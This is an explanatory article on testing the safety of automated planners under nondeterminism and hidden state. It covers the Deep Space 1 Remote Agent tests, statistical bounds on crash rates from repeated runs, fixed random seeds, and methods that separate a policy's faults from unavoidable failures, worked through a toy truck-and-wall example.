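# Testing the safety of AI planners when behaviour is nondeterministic and internal state is hidden

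## Planning modules as systems under test

A planning module, or planner, is the part of an automated system that chooses what the system does next. It takes a goal and a description of the current situation, and outputs an action or a sequence of actions for other components to carry out. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, list space missions, search and rescue, and logistics among the fields that already use planners. They regard these applications as safety-critical because a failure could be catastrophic.

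To test a planner for safety, an engineer runs it in chosen situations and checks whether its behaviour meets a stated safety requirement. This is ordinary software testing with two complications. The same test can end differently each time because of randomness in the planner, the machine or the surroundings. The planner may also have a memory or mode that the tester cannot see. How much these complications affect testing depends a good deal on how the planner works internally.

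### Four kinds of planner

A classical planner searches over a domain model, which describes every action open to the system, with the conditions that must hold beforehand and the changes the action brings about. In Shrinah and Eder's description, the planner receives this model, an initial state and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the state to the goal. A separate component, the executive, then carries out the sequence. Engineers write a new domain model for each application but hardly change the search engine. Even a flawless search can return an unsafe plan if the model is wrong. The organisers of the 2005 *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, reported that most errors are in the models.

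In a hand-written plan library, people do most of the planning in advance by writing recipes with conditions attached. At run time, the system only checks the conditions and follows the branches that apply. The plan language of NASA's K9 planetary rover, which Bensalem, Bozga and colleagues describe in an ICAPS workshop paper, gives an idea of what such recipes contain. A plan is a tree whose nodes are single tasks or blocks of further nodes. Each node can have time windows for starting, waiting and finishing, and a condition that must hold throughout. If a node fails, a flag on the enclosing block determines whether the rover continues to the next node or the whole block fails. A failure that reaches the top of the tree aborts the plan. A person can read all of this before the rover moves, which isn't possible with a neural network.

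A learned policy is a rule, produced by training and usually in the form of a neural network, that maps each observation to an action. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the network outputs a probability for every possible action and the system takes the most probable one. The review also distinguishes feed-forward networks, which have no memory and always give the same probabilities for the same observation, from recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier observations. This matters a great deal for testing because a recurrent network's choice can depend on events that the current observation no longer shows.

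Many working planners are hybrids, in which rules or search surround a learned part. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical example in self-driving cars. Neural networks predict where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go, a path-finding algorithm picks the route, a behaviour planner decides on lane changes and car-following in line with the traffic rules, and a motion planner turns the decision into speeds and steering angles. Some cars instead have an end-to-end design, in which one network maps sensor data directly to control commands, so the tester has no planner to examine separately. Agents built on language models are also hybrids, because ordinary software, often called a harness, passes the model's outputs to tools and returns the results.

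### The vocabulary of testing

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a testing problem as a system under test S, a domain D of possible inputs, an oracle O, a set of constraints C such as the available computing time, and a measure U of how good a set of tests is. The tester looks for the subset of D that scores best on U while satisfying C. Each of these terms needs some care when the system under test is a planner.

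The system under test is the planner and everything that runs with it in the test outside the tester's control. Engineers draw that boundary in different places. In the K9 work, Bensalem and colleagues took the plan as given and tested the platform that executed it, whereas someone testing a planner must test the plan itself. The boundary is easy to get wrong with language-model agents. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, a 2026 study of issue reports, examines failures that appear only when the model behaves in a particular way, such as passing an unusual argument to a tool. Replaying the user's inputs may therefore not reproduce the failure, so the study recommends that tests also preserve or imitate the model output that triggered it.

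A test case is the input that the tester chooses, and a trace is the sequence of inputs and outputs seen in one run. For learned policies, Betten and colleagues define a test case as a pair x = (s₀, key), where s₀ is the starting state and the key fixes every pseudo-random number that the simulator will draw. Running policy π on x yields a trace τ = exec(x, π), which lists the states, actions and rewards in order. They introduced the key to make each test case deterministic and the analysis cleaner, but a physical machine has no such key.

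The test oracle decides whether the observed behaviour is acceptable. In the same notation, it is a function of the trace, O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)), where the testing criterion TC gives 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. TC can be trivial to compute if it only has to detect a collision, but it is often harder. Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) defines it as the absence or unreliability of an oracle and counts it as a central challenge for machine-learning components. Even a reliable collision detector does not show whether the planner was at fault or the crash was unavoidable from the start.

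The oracle relies on a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The simplest form is a forbidden condition, such as touching an obstacle. A temporal-logic formula can express more because it refers to whole traces. For example, G ¬Error means that no error occurs at any step, where G is the operator for "always". Shrinah and Eder apply this formula to a toy domain model of a microwave oven. The model allows the oven to be started immediately, which leads to an error state, and a program that searches the model for violations reports that action as a counterexample. A planner whose goal is hot food will not return this one-step sequence, because it does not heat anything. The plan that achieves the goal closes the door first and is free of errors. A defect in a domain model is therefore a different finding from an unsafe plan, and the test has to include the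 goal.

The specification can also be a state machine, a set of states with the permitted transitions between them. A trace is then acceptable if the machine could have produced it. Bensalem and colleagues translated each K9 plan into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and used them to derive an observer that reads time-stamped events from the rover software. Some steps of the automata are not observable, so the observer accepts any trace that matches the observable part of at least one run of the model. This is model-based testing, in which the tester writes a model of the required behaviour and uses it to generate tests, to judge traces, or both. The model can be far smaller than the system, and the tester need not model the system's inner workings. A trace that the model cannot produce proves the system wrong, but the tester can conclude nothing about the system as a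 whole from an accepted trace.

### The Remote Agent planner

In May 1999, a program named the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes it as the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) explains how its parts worked together. A mission manager selected the goals for the next stretch of the mission, and the planner searched for a plan that met them. An executive broke the plan down into commands, and a diagnosis component inferred the spacecraft's condition and proposed repairs. Nobody on the ground could intervene after a plan was made and before it was executed. Either a wrong plan or a failure to produce one could endanger the spacecraft.

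The testers estimated that the planner had billions of possible inputs and outputs. Smith and colleagues therefore asked how a reasonable number of test cases could give adequate coverage, which is roughly how much of the relevant behaviour the tests exercise. They also asked, "How does one even measure coverage for a planner?" Testers of conventional programs can count the lines of code that have run, but the team knew of no such measure for planners and had no time to invent one.

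The engineers fell back on a method that had worked for conventional software. They described the planner's input by 20 parameters, including the starting time, the state of the camera and the length of the turns the spacecraft had to make, and chose a few values for each. In one set of tests, every pair of values from two different parameters appeared together in at least one case, except for combinations that the mission's rules excluded. The number of cases in such a set grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. When a case failed, the engineers found it hard to tell which value had caused the failure, so they added a second set in which each case differed from a known good input in a single value. One of the parameters was the seed for the random choices within the search, and they tried three seeds.

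The team used two oracles to judge the results. One checked only whether the planner had found a plan within its time limit. The other loaded the plan into a database and checked it against requirements in first-order logic, typically of the form "if activity A is in the plan, then activity B is also there, in the right temporal relation to A". The team wrote these requirements separately from the planner's domain model, because checking a plan against that model would show only whether the search had obeyed it. Spacecraft engineers reviewed the requirements in English. According to Tech Briefs, the checking program also counted the constraints that the tests had exercised. Even with this automation, 289 cases took six work-weeks. Machine time accounted for about a tenth of a week; people spent three weeks updating and debugging the tests, and much of the rest working out why cases had failed.

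The two parameter-based sets found 88% of the known defects in which the planner returned a wrong plan or none in time, but only about half of the known defects in its interfaces and search engine. These figures count only defects the team eventually found by some means, and the number still undiscovered is unknown. One defect depended on the exact values of three continuous quantities, so tests of pairs missed it. At the beginning of March 1999, new mission constraints forced the team to compress the main scenario from six days to two. Nayak and colleagues report that the slack between activities disappeared and the planner began to run out of time in its search. The team worked out by hand 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 more cases around them. These cases exposed two more defects, and an analysis of the results indicated that the planner would fail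 to find a plan at about 0.5% of all possible starting times.

The planner worked in flight, but Smith and colleagues wrote that they had no objective measure of its reliability. They were right not to rely on that success, because a few days in space exercise only a handful of inputs out of billions. In *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, Pecheur argued that the range of possible situations for software of this kind becomes so large, and so hard to control from outside, that testing scenario by scenario is very inefficient. He recommended analytic methods, especially model checking, in which a program systematically explores the states of a formal model.

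### A truck and a wall

The Remote Agent is too large to calculate with, so the following sections use a small invented example. A truck is d cells from a wall and moves at a speed v of 0, 1 or 2. At each step the planner changes the speed by at most one, and then the truck moves v cells. It crashes if d falls below 0. A brake command lowers the speed by one, or does nothing if the speed is already 0. In some trucks, one brake command per run may fail and leave the speed unchanged. The planner follows a fixed rule. If d is 3 or more, it speeds up, to at most 2, and otherwise it brakes. It is a reactive planner because it chooses afresh at every step from the current situation. The specification is a forbidden condition, d < 0, and the system under test is the planner and the truck together, including the brake.

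A single test run shows only one of the possible outcomes. A truck with an unreliable brake may stop safely in one run and crash in the next, even with the same planner and starting position. Something similar happened on Deep Space 1, though in the executive rather than the planner. Two concurrent threads could block each other permanently if one got ahead at the wrong moment. Nayak and colleagues report that this never happened in thousands of such races on the ground, but it happened in flight on the second day of the experiment. Research on learned policies has often set nondeterminism aside. For example, *Learning from the Test* (2026) assumes a deterministic environment in its main experiments, as did the work it builds on, and uses a statistical test for the case where results vary. The number of clean runs a tester needs depends on how rare the bad outcome is, which the tester usually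 doesn't know.

The same trace can also come from several internal states. On the first day of the Deep Space 1 experiment, telemetry showed the planner searching along a different path from the one engineers had seen on the ground, although conditions seemed practically identical. The engineers later traced the difference to a file of asteroid goals whose contents did not match the ground copy. The plan was correct, and an observer who saw only the plan might well have missed the difference. Similarly, in the truck example, a truck with a sound brake and a truck whose brake may still fail can produce exactly the same trace as long as every brake command works, but only the truck with the sound brake is certain to slow down at the next command.

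## Nondeterminism and what a test run can show

A tester who knows why a result varies may be able to bring about the dangerous outcome on purpose. In a simulator, for example, they can make the truck's brake fail at any step. On a real truck, they can usually only repeat the test and wait for the brake to fail.

### Where the variation comes from

The starting state is the easiest source of nondeterminism to control, because a tester working in a simulator can choose it. The choice can change the crash rate considerably. Suppose each brake command on the unreliable truck fails with probability 0.05 until one failure has occurred. From a standstill, the truck never crashes if it starts 3 cells from the wall, but it crashes in 5% of runs from 5 cells and in 9.75% from 6. Testers have less control over the starting state outdoors. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering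 Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested search-and-rescue drones in simulation and then tried to reproduce the failures in real flights. They left one failure out of the flights because they could not easily control conditions such as the positions of the GPS satellites.

An action can also have several possible outcomes. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark much like the truck and the wall, in which attempts to accelerate or slow down may fail. In the simulator, the tester can choose the outcome. On a physical truck, the tester can see from the speed that the brake has failed but normally can't control when it fails.

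Timing is harder to control. Two messages can arrive in either order, and two threads can interleave differently in each run. Testers can delay their own inputs, but they rarely control how the operating system schedules threads, and they may record events in a different order from the one in which they happened. *Testing by Dualization* (Li, 2022), a thesis on testing web servers and similar software, gives an example. A tester tells a server to overwrite a stored value, then asks for the value before the server has confirmed the change. If the old value comes back, the server may still be correct, because the network may have delivered the second request first. If the confirmation had arrived before the tester asked, the old value would show that the server was wrong, because no order of delivery could explain it.

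Some planners make random choices. A search may break ties at random, and a learned policy may draw its action from the probabilities it computes. The tester can control these choices if the program accepts a random seed, the number from which it generates all its random numbers. Without access to the seed, the tester sees only the resulting action.

The last source need not involve randomness. If a specification lets a car pass an obstacle on either side, a tester who has only the specification cannot predict which side the planner will choose, even if the planner is deterministic. The tester can observe the choice but not control it, and must accept either side, but can still reject some behaviour. Li describes a server that stores a number. It answers 0 to any request no larger than that number. To a larger request it answers 1, and it may then replace the stored number with any other.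 After a replacement, no single answer can be wrong, but two together can be. If the server answers 0 to a request of 5 and then 1 to a request of 3, the stored number would have to be at least 5 and also below 3. Li calls a tester rejection-sound if it rejects only systems that violate the specification, and rejection-complete if it can reject every such system given enough time. A tester that insists on one particular stored number is not rejection-sound, and one that accepts every answer is not rejection-complete.

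Li calls the freedom that a specification leaves to the system "internal nondeterminism". External nondeterminism arises in the environment through which the tester and the system interact, as with the reordered requests. A failing brake counts as internal if the system under test includes both the planner and the truck, and as external if it includes only the planner.

### Any crash, or too many crashes

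Suppose a truck crashes in 3 of 1,500 runs. It fails the test if the specification rules out every possible crash, but it may pass if the specification only limits how often crashes happen.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, define the strict, worst-case reading with a value function. For a policy π and a state s:

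V(s) is 1 if s is a fail state. Otherwise, V(s) is the maximum of V(s′) over all states s′ that can follow when π acts in s.

The policy is safe from s exactly when V(s) = 0. In the truck example, the planner eventually has to brake at speed 2, one cell from the wall. If the brake works, the truck moves to the wall at speed 1 without crossing it. If the brake fails, the truck crashes, which gives a state with value 1. Each earlier state takes the maximum value of its possible successors, so the starting state also has value 1, however unlikely the failure is. The result is the same as if an opponent chose every outcome, and Schmalz and Jain borrow one of their algorithms from the theory of games against such an opponent.

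Replacing the maximum with an average weighted by probability turns V into the crash rate. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) describes statistical model checking, which engineers can use to test whether a rate meets a limit. Each run is a yes-or-no trial. The tester decides between the hypotheses that the probability of correct behaviour is at least θ + δ and that it is at most θ − δ, where θ is the required probability. If the probability falls between these values, the tester tolerates either answer, because separating nearly equal rates would take very many runs.

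The table below gives the verdicts on four sets of results under both readings, with 95% confidence limits for the crash rate.

| Runs | Crashes | Requirement: no crash is possible | Requirement: crash rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive (rate could be 9.5%) |
| 299 | 0 | Inconclusive | Pass (rate below 1%) |
| 1,500 | 3 | Fail | Pass (rate below 0.52%) |
| 30 | 3 | Fail | Fail (rate above 2.8%) |

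Under the strict requirement, runs without failures are never enough on their own to pass a planner, unless the tester can assume that enough repetition will eventually show every possible outcome. Complete test suites rely on this assumption.

The two readings also call for different ways of running tests. Jain and colleagues look for crashes by fuzzing. At each step of the simulation, their program looks ahead at the states that could follow and favours those that seem closest to violating the safety condition. They ran each version of the search 1,000 times on every benchmark. On most of the benchmarks with random outcomes, the guided searches found far more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes uniformly at random did. Each of these runs is a counterexample under the worst-case reading, but their number does not estimate the crash rate, because the program picked the outcomes for their danger.

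The worst-case reading doesn't require knowing the probabilities, which are often guesses, but it depends heavily on which outcomes the modeller includes. The truck's brake can fail at most once per run. If every brake command could fail, any truck that moved towards the wall would be unsafe, and the test could no longer distinguish a careful planner from a reckless one. Jain and colleagues also point out that developers typically train such policies to maximise an average reward that counts reaching the goal as well as safety. A worst-case test is therefore stricter than the training objective. It is still reasonable where one crash is unacceptable, but a failure means little if the outcome that caused it is practically impossible.

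A crash rate is defined only once every choice has a probability, so the statement "one brake command may fail" does not determine one. Gerhold and Stoelinga (2015), in *ioco theory for probabilistic automata*, work with specifications that give probabilities for some choices and leave others open. A sequence of inputs and outputs has a definite probability only after a rule, called an adversary, settles the open choices. Each test has two verdicts. The system fails the output verdict if it produces something the specification does not allow, and it fails the statistical verdict if, over many repetitions, the frequencies don't fit the specified probabilities. Suppose a specification allows 5% of brake commands to fail. A brake that fails on 30 out of 100 commands would pass the output verdict, because each individual failure is allowed, but it would fail the statistical verdict.

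### Runs that settle nothing

Some runs don't test what the tester intended. SaFUZZ, a tool that Chambers and colleagues built, waits until the simulated drone reaches a chosen state and flight mode, then sends a command after a set delay. If the delay is too long, the drone may have already changed, perhaps from flying to hovering, and the command arrives in the wrong context. The researchers label such a run invalid, or inconclusive in more usual terms, and keep it separate from passes and failures.

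An inconclusive run must not count as a pass. If 12 of 20 runs pass and the other 8 are inconclusive, the tester has 12 clean runs, which show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 22%. Twenty clean runs would have lowered this bound to about 14%. Leaving out the inconclusive runs can also be misleading if whatever made them inconclusive also makes failure more likely. An overloaded computer, for instance, might both delay the command and make the drone more likely to crash.

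Timing can also make a deterministic fault look random. In one group of tests, Chambers and colleagues sent a command during take-off that should have handed control to a human pilot, with 20 runs for each range of delays. The command failed in every run with a delay of up to one second, in 65% of runs with a delay of one to five seconds, and in none with a longer delay. The drone begins take-off in one flight mode and then switches to another. The command always failed in the first mode and always worked in the second, which the team had not known. In the middle group, the delay ended before the switch in 65% of runs. Someone who saw only that group might conclude that the command works about a third of the time.

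A whole set of runs can be inconclusive too. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a method for testing AI agents, includes "inconclusive" as a possible verdict. In its example, an agent must succeed in at least 85% of runs and has succeeded in 90% so far. The lower end of the confidence interval is about 79%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With the same success rate over 200 runs, the lower end rises just above 85% and the agent passes.

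### How many runs

The truck's crash rate is easy to work out by hand. From d = 6 and v = 0, the planner speeds up twice and then keeps speed 2 for one step, which brings the truck to d = 1. The truck then needs two successful brake commands in a row to stop at d = 0, and it crashes if either fails. With a failure probability of 0.05 per command, a run ends safely with probability 0.95² = 0.9025 and in a crash with probability 0.0975.

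The chance that n independent runs all end safely is 0.9025ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 30, so 30 runs give the tester a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. If each command fails with probability 0.001, the tester needs 1,498 runs for the same chance. A truck with this failure rate would get through 30 runs without a crash about 94% of the time.

Seeing every kind of failure takes more runs than seeing one. The truck can crash because the first brake command fails or because the second does, and a 95% chance of seeing both kinds of crash takes 74 runs at the higher failure probability. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after a collector who needs the complete set. *ProbTest* (2025), a paper on testing programs with random behaviour, cites earlier work that applied the problem to random testing and to automated driving.

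If no crash has occurred, the tester can ask how high the crash rate could still be. With a crash rate p, n clean runs have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper 95% confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for n above 30, to remind them that a complication they have never seen can still happen. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers for three common targets: 29 clean runs for a rate below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The 95% means that a clean series of that length would occur less than 5% of the time if the true rate were above the bound, not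 that there is a 95% probability that the truck is safe.

A system that crashes occasionally needs more test runs to show that it meets the same limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the approximate interval p̂ ± z√(p̂/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose the limit is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%. By this formula, the tester needs about 770 runs to narrow the interval to ±0.5 percentage points, compared with 299 runs if none fails.

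### What the bound takes for granted

All these numbers assume that the runs are independent, which is false if something carries over from one run to the next, such as a hot brake or an entry in the planner's memory. In the extreme case, where the first run determines all the others, thirty clean runs provide no more evidence than one, and the upper bound after one clean run is 95%. To prevent carryover, Chambers and colleagues reset the entire simulated environment after every test. Someone testing real hardware can restart the software but can't undo the wear on the brake pads. Independence also matters within a run. If one brake fails with probability 0.1 and its backup with probability 0.2, both fail 2% of the time only if the failures are independent. When the dependence is unknown, the bounds in *R-BED* allow anything from 0 to 10%.

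The system must also stay the same throughout testing. A planner that keeps learning during the tests is slightly different in every run. Ordinary software development causes a similar problem. Chambers and colleagues tested a version of the drone software frozen in January 2024. By July 2025 the developers had made 889 further sets of changes to the main version, and the test results strictly applied only to the frozen version.

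Selection can make a series of runs without failures misleading, even if nothing changes during the series. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that developers may already have tuned a system to pass the test. Suppose they build ten versions of the truck, each with a crash rate of 9.75%, and submit any version that survives 30 runs. Each version has less than a 5% chance of surviving, but the chance that at least one does is about 38%. A tester who sees only the successful series will be far too confident that the truck is safe.

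Finally, the test conditions must occur as often in the tests as in use. If half the runs start at d = 3 and half at d = 6, the truck will crash in about 4.9% of them. If 90% of real journeys start at d = 6 and the rest at d = 3, the rate in use will be 8.8%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* corrects for this by sorting the tests into classes and weighting each class by its estimated frequency in use. That works well for differences the tester has thought of, but no weighting can make up for a condition that never appeared in the tests, as on Deep Space 1, where the two threads blocked each other only in flight.

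Simulators add errors of their own. Chambers and colleagues tried to reproduce six simulated failures with real drones and succeeded with four. The other two involved geofences, which are virtual boundaries that trigger a safety response, and the real drones behaved correctly. The simulator produced false alarms in these two cases, but it could just as well have missed a real failure.

### Fixing the random seed

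A computer's random numbers usually come from a fixed calculation that starts from a seed. The same program with the same seed therefore makes the same random choices again, provided that nothing else varies. This lets an engineer who is debugging replay a rare crash as often as necessary. Betten and colleagues include a key in each test case for the same purpose.

The drawback is that each key produces only one outcome. With a failure probability of 0.05 per command, about nine in ten keys lead the truck to a safe stop, and rerunning one of these keys always produces the same safe stop. To estimate the crash rate, the tester has to use a new key for each run. Testing with three seeds, as the Remote Agent team did, would miss a defect that appears with one seed in ten about 73% of the time.

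Betten and colleagues also remove the randomness from the policy itself by always taking its most probable action. This is fine if the deployed policy will do the same, but otherwise it can hide dangerous behaviour. For example, if a policy gives braking a probability of 60% and accelerating 40%, it will always brake in the test, but a deployed version that samples from these probabilities will accelerate in about 40% of such situations.

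A random seed that reproduced a crash may stop doing so after someone changes the planner, even if the defect is still there. If the new version uses one more random number early in the run, all the later ones shift, and the simulated brake failure may happen at a different moment or not at all. Before accepting a repair, the engineer should try many new seeds or, better, make the brake fail at the same critical point as before.

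Many systems have no seed that the tester can set. Li calls differences between one execution and the next inter-execution nondeterminism, and they can make a recorded failure hard to reproduce. For example, a web server may mishandle a request containing the timestamp it just sent. Replaying the recorded request will not trigger the error, because the server issues different timestamps in the new run. Li therefore stores an instruction to use the timestamp from the earlier response and fills in the value during the test. An engineer can describe a truck crash in the same way. "Make the first brake command at speed 2 fail" still works if a new planner reaches that point one step later, whereas "make the brake fail at step 4" may not.

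## Telling a planner's faults from unavoidable failures

A planner can crash during a test without having made a mistake. If a truck is one cell from a wall at speed 2 and its brake fails, it crashes whatever the planner does. An engineer who wants to improve the planner has to find out which crashes were avoidable and which decision made each one possible. Jain and colleagues developed a method for this in fully observable nondeterministic planning, where the planner sees the complete state and an action may have several outcomes with no stated probabilities.

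### Bugs and faults

The method compares the planner under test with the best planner possible. As before, the worst-case value V^π(s) is 1 if policy π can reach a fail state from state s, and 0 otherwise. The best value is the lowest that any policy achieves:

V*(s) = the minimum of V^π(s) over all policies π.

Jain and colleagues build their definitions on these two values:

- A state s is unsafe if V*(s) = 1, which means that no policy can guarantee to avoid every fail state from s. Otherwise s is safe.
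- A state s is a bug if V^π(s) = 1 but V*(s) = 0. The tested policy can fail from s although another policy would be safe.
- A decision (s, π(s)) is a fault if s is safe but at least one possible outcome of the action π(s) is an unsafe state.

The idea that a bug requires a better alternative comes from *Debugging a Policy*. Researchers first used its framework to find suboptimal plans. Jain and colleagues also use the word "unsafe" for fail states. Schmalz and Jain later gave the two kinds of state separate names, which is clearer because a truck can be in an unsafe state well before it hits anything.

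In the truck example, a state consists of the distance d, the speed v and whether the brake can still fail. When the brake can still fail, a truck at speed 1 is safe if d is at least 1. If the brake fails at d = 1, the truck rolls up to the wall, and the next brake command is certain to work. At speed 2 the truck needs three cells, because a failed command uses up two and it needs the third to slow to a stop. With only two cells, a failed command takes the truck to the wall at speed 2, and it cannot stop in time.

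The planner speeds up whenever d is at least 3, so from a standstill at six cells it produces this run:

| State (d, v) | Planner's decision | V^π | V* | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | Speed up | 1 | 0 | Bug |
| (5, 1) | Speed up | 1 | 0 | Bug |
| (3, 2) | Keep speed 2 | 1 | 0 | Bug, and the decision is a fault |
| (1, 2) | Brake | 1 | 1 | Unsafe state, so neither |

The run has three bugs but only one fault, at (3, 2), where the planner makes a bad decision. The planner did nothing wrong at (6, 0) or (5, 1), and these states are bugs only because of that later decision. Jain and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. By their definition, the state in which the car turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug. The number of bugs on a run is therefore a poor measure of the number of mistakes, and an engineer should repair the faults.

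If the planner brakes at (3, 2) instead, it is safe when it starts from (6, 0), but it still has other faults. From (5, 0), for example, it goes through (4, 1) to (2, 2), and speeding up at (4, 1) is a fault. Counting the one at (3, 2), the planner has four faults: speeding up at (3, 1) and (4, 1), and keeping speed 2 at (3, 2) and (4, 2).

A fault doesn't have to end in a crash. If the brake works at (2, 2), the truck reaches (1, 1), which is a safe state. Avoiding a crash from an unsafe state is possible but not guaranteed. A run can therefore leave the safe states, return to them by luck and leave them again, which is one way for a single run to contain several faults.

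Whether a decision is a fault also depends on the truck's brake. If the brake is sound, speed 2 is safe from d = 1, and none of the four decisions is a fault.

### Measuring the size of the repair

Jain and colleagues measure how large a change a bug needs by how often a safe policy would have to overrule the tested policy π. From a state s, the distance from π to another policy π′ is the largest number of steps, on any complete run of π′, at which π′ chooses a different action from π. The state is r-safe if some policy within distance r of π is safe from it. An r-safe state from which π can fail is an r-bug.

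The truck's state (6, 0) is a 1-bug, because a policy that differs from the planner's only at (3, 2) is safe. By contrast, if a planner always sped up, any safe policy would have to deviate from it infinitely often, so its bugs would not be r-bugs for any finite r.

Jain and colleagues describe a 1-bug as one that an engineer can fix by changing a single decision. That is true of (6, 0) but not of every 1-bug, because the distance counts changes along one run at a time. If an action has two possible outcomes, making the policy safe may require changing one decision after the first outcome and another after the second. The distance is still 1, even though two decisions change. The researchers also tried counting changes over the whole policy, but that took a great deal of computation.

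They calculate r-safety by turning it into a problem about costs. Every departure from π costs 1, and a fail state costs r + 1. J(s) is the lowest total cost that a policy can guarantee from s:

J(s) is r + 1 if s is a fail state and 0 if s is a goal. Otherwise, J(s) is the minimum over all actions a of [c(s, a) + max J(s′)], where the maximum is over the outcomes s′ of a, and c(s, a) is 0 if a = π(s) and 1 otherwise.

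A state s is r-safe exactly when J(s) ≤ r. For r = 1, J is 2 at (1, 2) because every action the truck can take there can end in a crash. At (3, 2), following the planner would give a value of 2, but overruling it once and braking gives 1, so J is 1. J is also 1 at (5, 1) and (6, 0).

The equation can have several solutions. A truck that stands still two cells from the wall returns to the same state at no cost, so the equation only requires J(2, 0) to equal itself, and both 0 and 1 satisfy it. The smallest solution is the correct one. To find it, Jain and colleagues start every value at 0 and raise it only when the equation requires a higher one. They can therefore use several standard algorithms for decision problems, including value iteration, which updates every state in turn, and LRTDP and LAO*, which concentrate on states that matter for the starting state.

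### From a crash to the decision behind it

The testing pipeline begins with the guided fuzzing described earlier, which needs an estimate of how close each state is to failure. Jain and colleagues write the failure condition as a combination of linear inequalities and take the difference between the two sides of each. They add these differences where all the inequalities must hold, and take the smallest where any one is enough. The truck fails when d ≤ −1, so its estimate is |d + 1| until it crashes and 0 afterwards. At (1, 2), a working brake leads to a state with an estimate of 1 and a failing brake to one with an estimate of 0, so the program makes the brake fail. If no outcome is clearly closer to failure, the program can look several steps further ahead.

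A test oracle then checks each state on the resulting run. V^π is 1 for every state on it, because the planner went from each of them to a failure. The oracle therefore only has to search for another policy that would have been safe from that state. If it finds one, the state is a bug.

Fault analysis uses the same search, but works backwards along the run and keeps its results. For the truck, it begins at (1, 2) and finds that no policy is safe from there. At (3, 2) it finds that braking is safe, but the planner's own choice leads to a state already found to be unsafe, so it reports a fault. At (5, 1) and (6, 0) the planner's choices lead to safe states, so it reports no fault. An unsafe run that starts in a safe state always contains at least one fault, because at some step it must pass from a safe state to an unsafe one.

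### How TarjanSafe decides whether a state is safe

Most of the work lies in deciding whether a safe policy exists. Jain and colleagues wrote a search for this called TarjanSafe. It uses an algorithm that Tarjan published in 1972 for finding groups of states that can all reach one another. To examine a state s, TarjanSafe does the following:

1. If s is a fail state, or an earlier part of the search recorded it as unsafe, it returns "unsafe". If s is a goal, or already recorded as safe, it returns "safe".
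2. Otherwise it puts s on a stack of states under examination and picks an action.
3. It examines every possible outcome of the action in the same way. If an outcome is already on the stack, the run has gone round in a circle, and TarjanSafe assumes for the moment that this outcome is safe.
4. If every outcome passes, s passes too. If one of them is unsafe, it drops the action and tries the next.
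5. If no actions are left, it records s as unsafe.

A run that loops forever without reaching a fail state is safe, but the assumption in step 3 can still be wrong. Suppose state A passes only because one of its outcomes leads back to state B, which is still on the stack. If B later proves unsafe, the result for A no longer holds. TarjanSafe therefore doesn't record a state as safe until it has checked the whole group of states that depend on one another. Tarjan's algorithm identifies this group by tracking how far back down the stack each state's outcomes lead.

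In the truck example, suppose the search starts at (3, 2) and first tries keeping the speed, which leads to (1, 2). Keeping the speed again would crash the truck, and braking might, so the search records (1, 2) as unsafe and tries braking at (3, 2) instead. If the brake works, the truck reaches (2, 1), brakes again, and comes to rest one or two cells from the wall, depending on whether the second command fails. If the first command fails, the truck reaches (1, 2), but this is a different state from the earlier (1, 2) because the brake can no longer fail, so the truck stops at the wall. A truck at rest can stay there for ever, which is a circle of one state, so every branch ends safely and (3, 2) is safe.

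To test r-safety, TarjanSafe allows at most r departures from the tested policy and skips any action that would exceed this budget. For each state, it records the smallest budget found to be enough to stay safe and the largest found to be too small.

### Results on thirteen benchmarks

Jain and colleagues tested the pipeline on puzzles such as blocksworld, where a program moves blocks between stacks, on logistics problems, and on control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. In several of the benchmarks, a truck picks up packages along a line and must not drive past the end. The policies were neural networks without memory. For the benchmarks they created themselves, they chose the best-performing network that was not safe, so that there would be unsafe behaviour to find.

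None of the five versions of the fuzzer found an unsafe run in blocksworld, so the later steps, which depend on the fuzzer, had nothing to analyse. This is only weak evidence that the blocksworld policies were safe, because the fuzzer could miss an unsafe run that may need outcomes the distance estimate doesn't favour.

Where there were unsafe runs, the oracles took less than a second on almost all states, though each search was allowed up to 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory per state. TarjanSafe without a budget was the most effective overall, but LRTDP was slightly better at the hardest cases, in which the search had to prove that no safe policy existed. Value iteration almost always ran out of memory because it lists the states before it starts.

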